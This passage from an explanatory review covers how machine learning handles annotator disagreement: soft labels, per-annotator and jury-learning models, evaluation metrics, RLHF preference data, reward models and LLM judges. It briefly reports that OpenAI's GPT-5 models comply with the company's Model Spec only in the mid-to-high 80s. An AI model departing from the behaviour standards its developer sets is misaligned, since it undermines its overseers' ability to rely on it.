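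|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | One label | One merged label per item |
| Soft labels | The share of annotators who would choose each label | Several labels per item |
| One output per annotator | Each annotator's label | Annotator identifiers and many labels from each person |
| Annotator embeddings | Each annotator's label | Annotator identifiers and some labels from each person |
| Jury learning | The verdict of a chosen panel | The same, plus any trait used to choose the panel |

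### Predicting how annotators split

Suppose six of ten annotators call a post toxic. During training, a model that gives "toxic" a probability of q incurs a penalty, and the training process adjusts the model to reduce it. With the majority label as the target, the penalty is −ln q. With a soft label, it is the cross-entropy

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The two targets penalise the same predictions very differently:

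| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Penalty against the majority label | Penalty against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

When six of ten annotators label a post "toxic", training on the majority label pushes the model's predicted probability of "toxic" towards 99%, whereas the soft-label penalty is lowest at exactly 60%. Soft labels need no annotator identifiers and almost no change to the model. A developer can get the same effect by training on ten copies of the post, six labelled "toxic" and four "not toxic", because the average penalty over the copies has the same formula.

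With few annotators, the majority label depends partly on chance, so majority labels do not always produce so much false certainty. Imagine many similar posts, each of which 60% of people would call toxic. If three annotators label each post, the majority label will be "toxic" for about 65% of them (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). A model that can't tell these posts apart would learn a probability of about 65%, close to the true 60%. Soft labels may therefore help less than the example of a single post suggests, although a model that memorises its training posts could still become overconfident.

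A soft label also doesn't record who disagreed. Two posts can each be labeled toxic by 60% of annotators even if everyone who labeled the first non-toxic labeled the second toxic.

### Predicting each annotator's answer

In 2022, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran described a model with one output per annotator. A shared encoder, usually a pretrained language model, turns each text into a list of numbers. A small separate classifier for each annotator then turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. In the notation of Xu and Jurgens, slightly simplified, training minimises

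Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, pⱼ(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢⱼ is the label annotator j gave it, pⱼ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction of that label, and ℓ is a penalty such as cross-entropy. The second sum covers only the annotators who labelled the item, so nobody has to label everything. All the labels help to train the encoder, but only an annotator's own labels train that annotator's classifier.

This is a problem when people label few items. Common encoders summarise a text in 768 numbers, so each classifier has hundreds of weights to learn, and a crowd worker may have supplied only 20 labels. Annotator embeddings reduce the problem by describing each person with a short list of numbers, eⱼ, which the model learns during training. The prediction is then

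p(y | x, j) = softmax(φ(h, eⱼ))

where h is the encoder's summary of the text, φ is a function that combines the two lists, and softmax turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1. Everyone shares φ. Annotators who label alike end up with similar numbers, so one person's labels can improve predictions about another. Film recommendation systems work in much the same way.

Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, compared these designs on three judgments about arguments: how concrete a German text is, and whether the conclusion of an English argument is valid and whether it is novel. Each dataset had five annotators. All five labelled every German text, but for validity one annotator supplied 739 training labels and another only 85. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each annotator and averaged the five:

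| Model | Concreteness | Validity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 26.1 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| Trained on majority labels | 53.8 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 54.6 | 44.0 | 41.8 |
| One output per annotator | 50.8 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Annotator embeddings | 57.8 | 66.0 | 62.0 |

Embeddings gave the best score on all three tasks, by a wide margin where some annotators had supplied few labels. On concreteness, the model with one output per annotator did worse than the model trained on majority labels, even though every annotator had labelled all 788 training texts.

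However, the winning model almost never predicted that annotators would disagree. One of the German texts was "Zugeparkter Radweg", a bike lane blocked by parked cars. One annotator rated its concreteness low, two intermediate and two high, but the model predicted "intermediate" for all five. The model's 18-point lead over the majority model on validity therefore can't come mainly from predicting who would dissent. It may have learned to judge arguments better because it trained on about 2,150 individual labels, while the majority model trained on 746 merged ones. A version with a separate encoder for each annotator correctly predicted four of the five bike lane ratings, but it scored lower on validity and novelty. It also needs a copy of the language model for every annotator, which would be impractical with thousands of annotators.

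### Letting the deployer choose a jury

A model that predicts individual answers still has to combine them if a platform needs one decision. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person deploying the model decide whose answers count:

1. The deployer describes the twelve members of a jury, for example six women and six men.
2. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description.
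3. A model based on annotator embeddings predicts how each juror would rate the post, and the system averages the twelve ratings.
4. The system repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and takes the median of the 100 averages.

As a formula, the verdict on post x is

V(x) = medianₜ [(1/12) Σⱼ ŷⱼ(x)]

where t is one of the 100 juries, the sum covers its members, and ŷⱼ(x) is juror j's predicted rating. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 by five people. There were 17,280 raters in all, and each had rated at least 20 comments. A verdict of 1 or more counted as toxic.

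The model predicted individual ratings much better than a standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. The standard classifier was off by 0.90 points on average, and the full model by 0.61. A version given only annotators' group memberships, such as race and gender, was off by 0.81. The improvement was especially large for Black annotators, for whom the average error was 1.12 points with the standard classifier and 0.65 with the full model.

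The make-up of the jury can determine the verdict. Suppose the model predicts that former reporters would rate the post about journalists 1.3 on average and everyone else 0.6. A jury of six reporters and six others gives an average of 0.95, so the platform leaves the post up. If a seventh reporter replaces one of the others, the average rises to 1.01 and the post counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which helps a deployer see how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

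Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed those designed by 16 of them. On average, the share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. These juries changed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators had disagreed about more than usual.

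The comparison changed both the model and the people it represented, so the 14% can't be attributed to the moderators' choices alone. Running the jury model with the dataset's ordinary mix of annotators would have separated the two effects. The figure also doesn't show that the new decisions were better, and "better" is hard to define without first deciding whose opinion should count.

Jury learning leaves that value judgment to the deployer. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries. The platform could still ignore objections, as it could with a published content policy. In one of their imagined examples, members of a social network test juries and agree on one together,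 which would give them a real say in the choice.

The comparison with a court is also loose. In American courts, no single person selects the jury, and jurors hear evidence and deliberate. Here, a model predicts the votes of people who once rated 20 or more comments, and those people may never learn what their simulated votes decided.

### Accuracy when the gold label is disputed

A classifier can match every gold label and still make decisions that many people reject. If 60% of people consider a post toxic, the answer "toxic" counts as correct against the majority label, although 40% disagree with it. With few annotators, the gold label is also unreliable. The majority of a three-person panel would label such a post toxic about 65% of the time, so two panels would reach opposite majorities on about 46% of such posts (2 × 0.648 × 0.352). Even the best model could match one panel's labels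 only about 65% of the time.

A test could instead measure how many people would agree with each decision. But some of the recorded disagreement comes from annotators' slips, and a model shouldn't lose points for failing to reproduce them. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to remove the slips first. They define a person's "primary label" for an item as the label they would choose most often if asked many times.

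The method first estimates p_flip, the probability that a recorded label differs from the annotator's primary label. When the same person labels an item twice, the two answers differ if exactly one of them is a slip. With two possible labels, the rate of self-disagreement r is therefore

r = 2 p_flip (1 − p_flip), which gives p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed 25.6% of their answers about offensive language, which would make p_flip about 0.15. The next step adjusts the share p of annotators who chose a label:

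p* = (p − p_flip) / (1 − 2 p_flip)

For the post that 60% called toxic, p* is (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 64%. If 90% had called it toxic, slips alone could explain the other 10%, so the method would treat the post as unanimous. Finally, the tester draws many primary labels for each item from the adjusted shares and scores the model against all of them.

Few datasets have enough repeated labels to estimate p_flip for each person and item, so the researchers pool items with similar levels of disagreement. Where there are no repeats, they estimate it from how well one person's labels can be predicted from other people's. This second approach is risky for small minorities because a settled but unusual opinion is hard to predict, so the method may treat it as a mistake.

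The correction can be large. On a popular dataset of toxic comments, models had reached a ROC AUC of 0.95, meaning that they scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 95% of the time. Guessing would get 0.5. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a hypothetical classifier that matched every majority label would score only 0.73 against people's primary labels. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

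The fall from 0.95 to 0.73 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the imaginary classifier answers only "toxic" or "not toxic", while ordinary models are scored on how well they rank comments. If a dataset has equal numbers of comments that 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of people call toxic, yes-or-no majority answers have an AUC of 0.75 against individual opinions, but ranking the comments by those percentages gives 0.825. The yes-or-no figure is still relevant to a platform, which has to remove a comment or leave it up. A requester can also calculate such a limit from a pilot of about 1,000 items before paying for a full dataset.

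### Comparing predicted and actual shares

When a model predicts shares, a tester needs to measure how far they are from the annotators' shares. Common measures can rank the same predictions differently. For a post that 60% of annotators called toxic, they give:

| Predicted share | Correct by majority label? | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Soft Brier score | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
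| 60% | Yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| 99% | Yes | 1.85 | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.62 |
| 40% | No | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |

Cross-entropy has several faults. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 here but 0 on a unanimous post, so average scores can't be compared across datasets with different amounts of disagreement. It also scores predictions of 80% and 40% differently, though both are equally far from the actual share of annotators, and the penalty becomes infinite if a model assigns zero probability to a label that somebody chose.

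Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual share of each label, so it is easy to interpret. With two labels, it is twice the error in either label's share. But *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model can score well on disputed items just by predicting about 50% for every item.

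Manhattan distance can also favor a wrong prediction when there are few annotators. Suppose 60% of people would call a post toxic. Three annotators can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and a model would get a lower expected distance by predicting 67% than by predicting 60%. Cross-entropy and the soft Brier score don't have this fault. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives a formula for the soft Brier score, which squares the gaps before adding them, so one large error raises the score more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

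The entropy gap compares the model's uncertainty with the amount of human disagreement. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) uses it alongside several other measures. On its own, it can be badly misleading. In the table, a prediction of 40% gets a perfect score because a 40–60 split is as uncertain as a 60–40 split, even though the prediction puts the majority on the wrong side.

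Ratings on a scale need a measure that accounts for their order. If everyone rates a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting that everyone will say 2 is a much smaller mistake than predicting 6, but Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases. Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of ratings that would have to move by how far they would have to move, which gives 1 for the first prediction and 5 for the second. Its maximum depends on the length of the scale, so scores on different scales aren't directly comparable. With only two labels, Wasserstein distance is equivalent to Manhattan distance, as *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) notes.

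### The 2025 shared task

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions in which research teams train models on the same disputed labels. The organisers of the 2025 edition dropped cross-entropy because of its faults and used Manhattan and Wasserstein distances instead. They also added a second task, predicting each annotator's own label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report results from 15 teams on four datasets, one of which was VariErr, the inference data with annotators' reasons. On the second task, the best systems did as follows:

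| Dataset | Annotators | Best system's error | Error from always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Inference | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

The error on the two rating scales is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, as a percentage of the scale. For irony and inference, it is the rate of wrong answers.

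The gain on irony was small, and only one team did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task hard. This can't be the whole explanation, because systems improved more on the sarcasm data, which had more annotators and fewer labels from each (about 37, versus about 186 for irony). The irony data also covered nine languages. The very good results on the last two datasets may not carry over to others, because the leading systems used explanations written by the four annotators, which few datasets include.

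The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a large language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible to predict the next one. Those labels greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model.

Predicting each annotator's label was also a good way to predict the share of annotators who would choose each label. The three best systems on the first task did this and then counted the predicted labels. For irony, even the best system's predicted shares were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every item the same shares.

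### What majority labels hid in Arabic sexism detection

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) tested how much difference these training methods make when only three people label each item. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they split two to one on 34% of the comments.

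Careless answers probably explain only a minority of these splits. When annotators saw 96 of the comments again, they repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time. By the formula for p_flip, this implies that about 3% of answers were careless. If carelessness were equally likely for every answer, it would split annotators on only about 10% of the comments where they really agreed.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, and with one output per annotator. The models predicted the majority label about equally well with all three methods, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "sexist" and "not sexist") between 0.751 and 0.755. The average Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each label fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with one output per annotator.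 The average error in each share was therefore 25.4 percentage points with majority labels and 23.5 with one output per annotator.

Even this small gain is uncertain. Only 5 of 16 comparisons with majority labels showed a clear difference in distance, and one of those was for the worse. The measure may also have favoured the models with one output per annotator. Three predicted votes give the same four possible shares as three real ones, and Manhattan distance gives better scores to predictions that match those shares exactly.

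Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but took them further away on unanimous comments in six. The models seem to have become less confident in general, rather than less confident specifically on the comments that divide people. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether the models were less certain about disputed comments than about unanimous ones. The best model scored 0.672, compared with 0.5 for guessing and about 0.6 for a simple model based on word counts. A platform that used the best model to send divisive comments to human moderators would miss many of them.

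Individual labels were more useful for understanding the models' mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and AraBERT, one of the trained Arabic models, had similar macro-F1 scores on the combined dialects (0.799 and 0.771), but the two kinds of model made opposite mistakes. The Arabic models missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3% to 11%. But GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged many harmless comments, including religious advice on modest dress, even when its prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism.

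The researchers examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged and the Arabic models had not. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators had called 23 of the 35 not sexist. A model that flags those 23 disagrees with every annotator. The errors they examined also included 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had called not sexist. For 14 of these, one annotator had chosen sexist, so a model lost points for agreeing with that annotator. An overall score counts these errors the same as errors where the model disagreed with all three annotators.

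This study's evidence supports using individual labels more strongly for testing than for training. A developer who needs one decision per comment would have lost little by training on majority labels, but would have needed the individual labels to find out which errors most people would object to.

### Predicting people outside the dataset

Most of these experiments test how well a model predicts the labels of annotators who were in its training data, but a platform's users are rarely the people who labelled its data. Every annotator in the 2025 shared task's test sets also appeared in training, and the same is true of the experiments on arguments and Arabic comments. Models that learn a separate output or embedding for each annotator have none for someone who wasn't in the training data.

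The most direct remedy is to collect some labels from newcomers. Heinisch and colleagues suggest that an application could ask each new user to label a few examples, then refine its predictions as the user adds more. Their embedding model did fairly well even though one annotator had supplied only 85 validity labels. Asking users for labels would suit a personal content filter, but it doesn't help predict how thousands of strangers would react to a post.

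A developer could instead predict newcomers' answers from the groups they belong to. In the jury learning results, using people's groups reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, and also identifying the individuals reduced it to 0.61, so groups alone provided about a third of the improvement. Xu and Jurgens warn that where a group has supplied few labels, a model's predictions may reflect stereotypes of its members. A jury with two seats for such a group could then appear to include its members' views while actually counting stereotypes of them.

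## Preference labels and labels written by AI models

An answer to an open question, such as which necklace makes a better gift, is rarely right or wrong. Developers therefore train chatbots partly on preference labels, which are judgments of which answer is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two or more answers to the same request.
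2. An annotator picks the better answer or ranks them all.
3. The developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to predict the annotators' choices.
4. The chatbot writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The most common reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that people's choices depend only on the gap between two scores:

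P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting value of r_A − r_B is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Step 4 can make the chatbot give this narrow majority's preferred answer almost every time. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first and β is 0.1, it becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to give A as B. It would give A 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer B.

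### Who decides what "better" means

InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example of how written instructions affect preference labels. OpenAI asked about 40 contractors to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same two answers could therefore receive opposite labels at the two stages, even if the contractors' opinions of them stayed the same.

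OpenAI also chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. This is a reasonable way to find people who understand the task, but it screens out people who understand it and disagree. Most comparisons had only one annotator, so OpenAI could not tell from the data where others would have chosen differently. Xu and colleagues note that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several people's judgments into one label.

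OpenAI's current written standard is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026, which is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers who build on the models can direct them within those boundaries, and users can direct them within the developers' limits.

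Röttger and colleagues defend this arrangement, in which the requester chooses the rule and states it openly. But values such as "care" leave much more to interpretation than Twitter's list of protected groups did. Publishing the Spec also doesn't reveal how annotators or AI models applied it to particular answers, and the models don't always follow it. In OpenAI's tests of text conversations, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance.

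The form of the question also affects the label. If annotators must choose between two answers, one who thinks both are terrible and one who thinks both are excellent may give the same label. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that such comparisons favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. Rating each answer separately preserves more detail, though Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that ratings and comparisons capture related but distinct judgments.

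### Why people prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two preference datasets that include each annotator's judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers derived preferences from the ratings. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

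The researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Seven of them were:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several possible meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
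| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Faults in an answer, such as false statements | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. In one pair, the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed this in 356 words and the other took 53 words to say that it depends on the person, so preferring either one doesn't look like a mistake.

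The table doesn't quite support Xu and colleagues' estimate, drawn from this study, that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. The last row counts faults in the chatbots' answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. Two people can both notice a false date in an otherwise excellent answer and disagree about how much it matters. Conversely, an annotator may have clicked the wrong button on a pair where the researchers attributed the disagreement to length.

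Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the answers, as Sandri and colleagues did for offensive language. When three of the researchers classified another 50 split pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The percentages would also be easier to interpret alongside figures for pairs on which annotators agreed, since those answers often differ in length too. The study makes a good case that most split pairs contain something on which reasonable people could disagree. A researcher would have to ask the same annotators again to find out how many of the disagreements would last.

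If style causes so much of the disagreement, a single company-wide style rule will displease many people. The October 2026 Spec drops much of OpenAI's detailed style guidance and adds a section on using conversations and memories to work out what a user wants. If a chatbot remembers that a user likes short answers, no one has to decide how long answers should be for everyone. This would not work for dangerous requests, because answering them may harm people other than the user.

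### What reward models do with split pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models did not give two answers similar scores when people were divided over which was better, as a model that accounted for disagreement would. One model, trained to predict the average helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, scored the answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. The gap was 0.86 points when most annotators considered the answers equally good.

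The researchers then checked whether a small gap between two answers' scores could identify the pairs that strongly split annotators. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Training on every annotator's judgment instead of the merged label did not help. One score per answer cannot distinguish a pair that everyone finds about equal from a pair with strong supporters on both sides.

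Their alternative predicts an average score and a spread for each answer, so the gap between two answers' scores also has a spread. A gap of at least 1.5 points in either direction counts as a strong preference. Suppose answer A scores 0.4 points higher than answer B on average. If the standard deviation of the gap is 0.5, about 1% of people should strongly prefer A and almost nobody should strongly prefer B. If it is 2, about 29% should strongly prefer A and 17% should strongly prefer B, but a standard reward model would treat the two cases alike.

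This model predicted individual preferences about as accurately as standard models and was better at finding split pairs, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicted how many annotators would give each rating, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The improvements are real but modest, and a developer who relied on either model would still miss many disputes. Even if a model found every dispute, somebody would have to decide whether the chatbot should follow the majority, ask the user or offer both kinds of answer.

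### Datasets that keep people's differences

Some researchers have collected preference data to study how people differ. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from AI, wrote their own messages, and rated the competing replies on a scale from 1 to 100. Their ratings are linked to their profiles, so anyone using the data can check whether a model that suits one group also suits another.

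Letting participants choose their own topics makes the conversations more realistic but the ratings harder to compare. If one participant asks about abortion and another about recipes, the difference in their scores may reflect the topics more than the participants' values. Separating these effects requires many people to rate the same answers.

Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For some prompts, at least ten people judged the answers. The team had first surveyed 15,000 people in those countries and found that their preferences varied more than the answers of 21 language models did. This is a serious problem for preference data, because annotators cannot choose a kind of answer that no model has written. If every answer recommends putting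 one's career before one's parents, the labels will not show that some annotators would have preferred the opposite advice.

The team therefore had a model write four answers designed to reflect different values. This widens the choice, much as adding categories to a label taxonomy does, but the researchers and the model still determine which values appear.

### OpenAI's survey of public views

OpenAI has also asked the public about the standard itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for having the Spec is that the company wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They did not read the Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained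 the ranking. OpenAI had written the requests with AI and generated three of the four answers to represent different opinions.

OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

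The 80% figure may overstate public support for the Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where the Spec was vague, the model could have favored answers that people tend to like. Participants would then have been agreeing partly with preferences the model had learned from other people, not only with the Spec. OpenAI could have tested this by having the model rank the answers without the Spec.

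The survey also gave participants limited influence. At OpenAI, a researcher drafted some proposed changes to the Spec after reading participants' rankings and explanations, and an AI system generated others from the same responses. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the AI system missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest, without asking participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It was also less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

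OpenAI had a fair reason not to adopt the results automatically. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so someone might approve a politically persuasive message without considering the effect of a chatbot sending similar messages to millions of people. That justifies more deliberation, but not necessarily leaving the decision to the company. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, but it published the data, so others can study who disagreed.

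### When people check a model's labels

Many requesters now have a language model suggest a label, which a person then accepts or corrects. This should combine the model's speed with human judgment, but the suggestion may pull the person's answer towards it, an effect called anchoring. Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that annotators are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. They add that people can check only a small sample of the labels when a dataset contains millions.

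Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested anchoring in a 2025 experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. Seeing a model's suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. Annotators adopted many of the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Models then scored better against those labels.

Showing annotators a model's suggestions can inflate the model's score when it is tested on their labels. For example, suppose unaided annotators would agree with a model on 70 of 100 posts. If they see its suggestions first and accept half of the 30 they would have disagreed with, agreement rises to 85, and the model appears 15 points more accurate although it has not changed. Agreement among the annotators will probably rise too, because they all saw the same suggestions, and a requester could mistake this for better quality.

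In another 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions for an annotation task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report them. Annotators paid by the item have the same incentive to avoid extra work by clicking "accept", particularly if disagreeing means writing an explanation.

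Anchoring can improve a label, as when a model's correct suggestion of "sidewinder" sways an annotator who would otherwise have chosen "viper". The danger is greater when the label depends on people's opinions, because the requester may record the model's opinion as the annotators'. A simple safeguard is to have people label a random sample without seeing any suggestions, as the human reviewers of Song and colleagues' images did.

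### When a model is the judge

Developers also use language models instead of people to judge which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues tested a popular set of instructions for such a judge on the MultiPref pairs. The judge named a winner for 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed, so, like the reward models, it gave almost no indication of which pairs were contested.

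When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. It also favoured refusals that offered a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help over those that only said no.

Such preferences can determine which chatbot appears better. The researchers looked for divisive requests in WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge to score answers to real users' requests. Among the 50 requests that their reward model rated as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favoured compliance every time. In six others, one chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge favoured the other chatbot in five of them. A developer may have good reasons to prefer caution or clarification, but this test would penalise its chatbot for either.

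In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) studied how language models handle questions on which people have no consensus. The models could give nuanced answers when they wrote freely, but tended to take a side when acting as judges or debaters. Part of the problem may lie in the task, because a judge that must name a winner cannot report that both positions are reasonable.

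### Can models predict how people will disagree?

A model could instead estimate how many people would choose each label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on hate speech, emotions in social media posts, and the HelpSteer2 preferences. They compared ordinary chatbots with DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which had learned to reason at length by solving problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming.

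For each dataset, the researchers selected about 200 items on which between a third and a half of the annotators had rejected the majority label. They gave the models the original guidelines and asked what percentage of annotators would choose a label. The table shows the average error in percentage points across five sizes of model:

| | Preferences | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
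|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbots, answering at once | 27.2 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 27.9 | 22.3 |
| Ordinary chatbots, told to reason first | 20.2 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 21.7 | 19.3 |
| Models trained to reason at length | 24.0 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 24.6 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that training models to reason at length makes them worse at predicting strong disagreement. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that reasoning seems to help but this kind of training seems to remove some of the benefit. The reasoning models did worse on every dataset than ordinary chatbots that reasoned briefly, but better on four of the five than those that answered at once. When the prompt included five examples, the reasoning models did worse on four of the five datasets than chatbots that answered at once, which fits Ni and colleagues' conclusion better. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer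 rarely produced a significant improvement.

None of these averages is good. The researchers chose items with shares between 33% and 67%, so a model that always answered "50%" could never be wrong by more than 17 points. The models had no information about how the items were selected, and always answering "50%" would be useless on ordinary data. But the large errors mean that the models often predicted much more agreement than there was, or predicted the wrong majority.

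The researchers also read 40 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 and V3, an ordinary chatbot from the same company, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 focused on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people's backgrounds might differ. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the reasoning model treated the task as prescriptive. That could help a requester who wants one rule applied, but it is a poor way to predict the results of an opinion survey.

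Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not solve the problem either, because its answers are more like one person's repeated answers than a panel's. The study sampled ten answers from each model and counted them as ten annotators' labels. In 98% of the comparisons on divisive items, this estimated the human split less accurately than asking the model for a percentage.

People's labels remain useful for this reason. On randomly chosen posts about hate speech and emotions, small models trained on thousands of human judgments predicted the share of people choosing each label better than large language models did. The small models failed on chatbot preferences, where even the best large model's predictions of which pairs would divide people correlated at only 0.23 with the actual disagreement. Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, likewise found that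 prompted models failed to recover the structure of human disagreement, even when they reasoned step by step. Ni and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### The case for and against AI annotators

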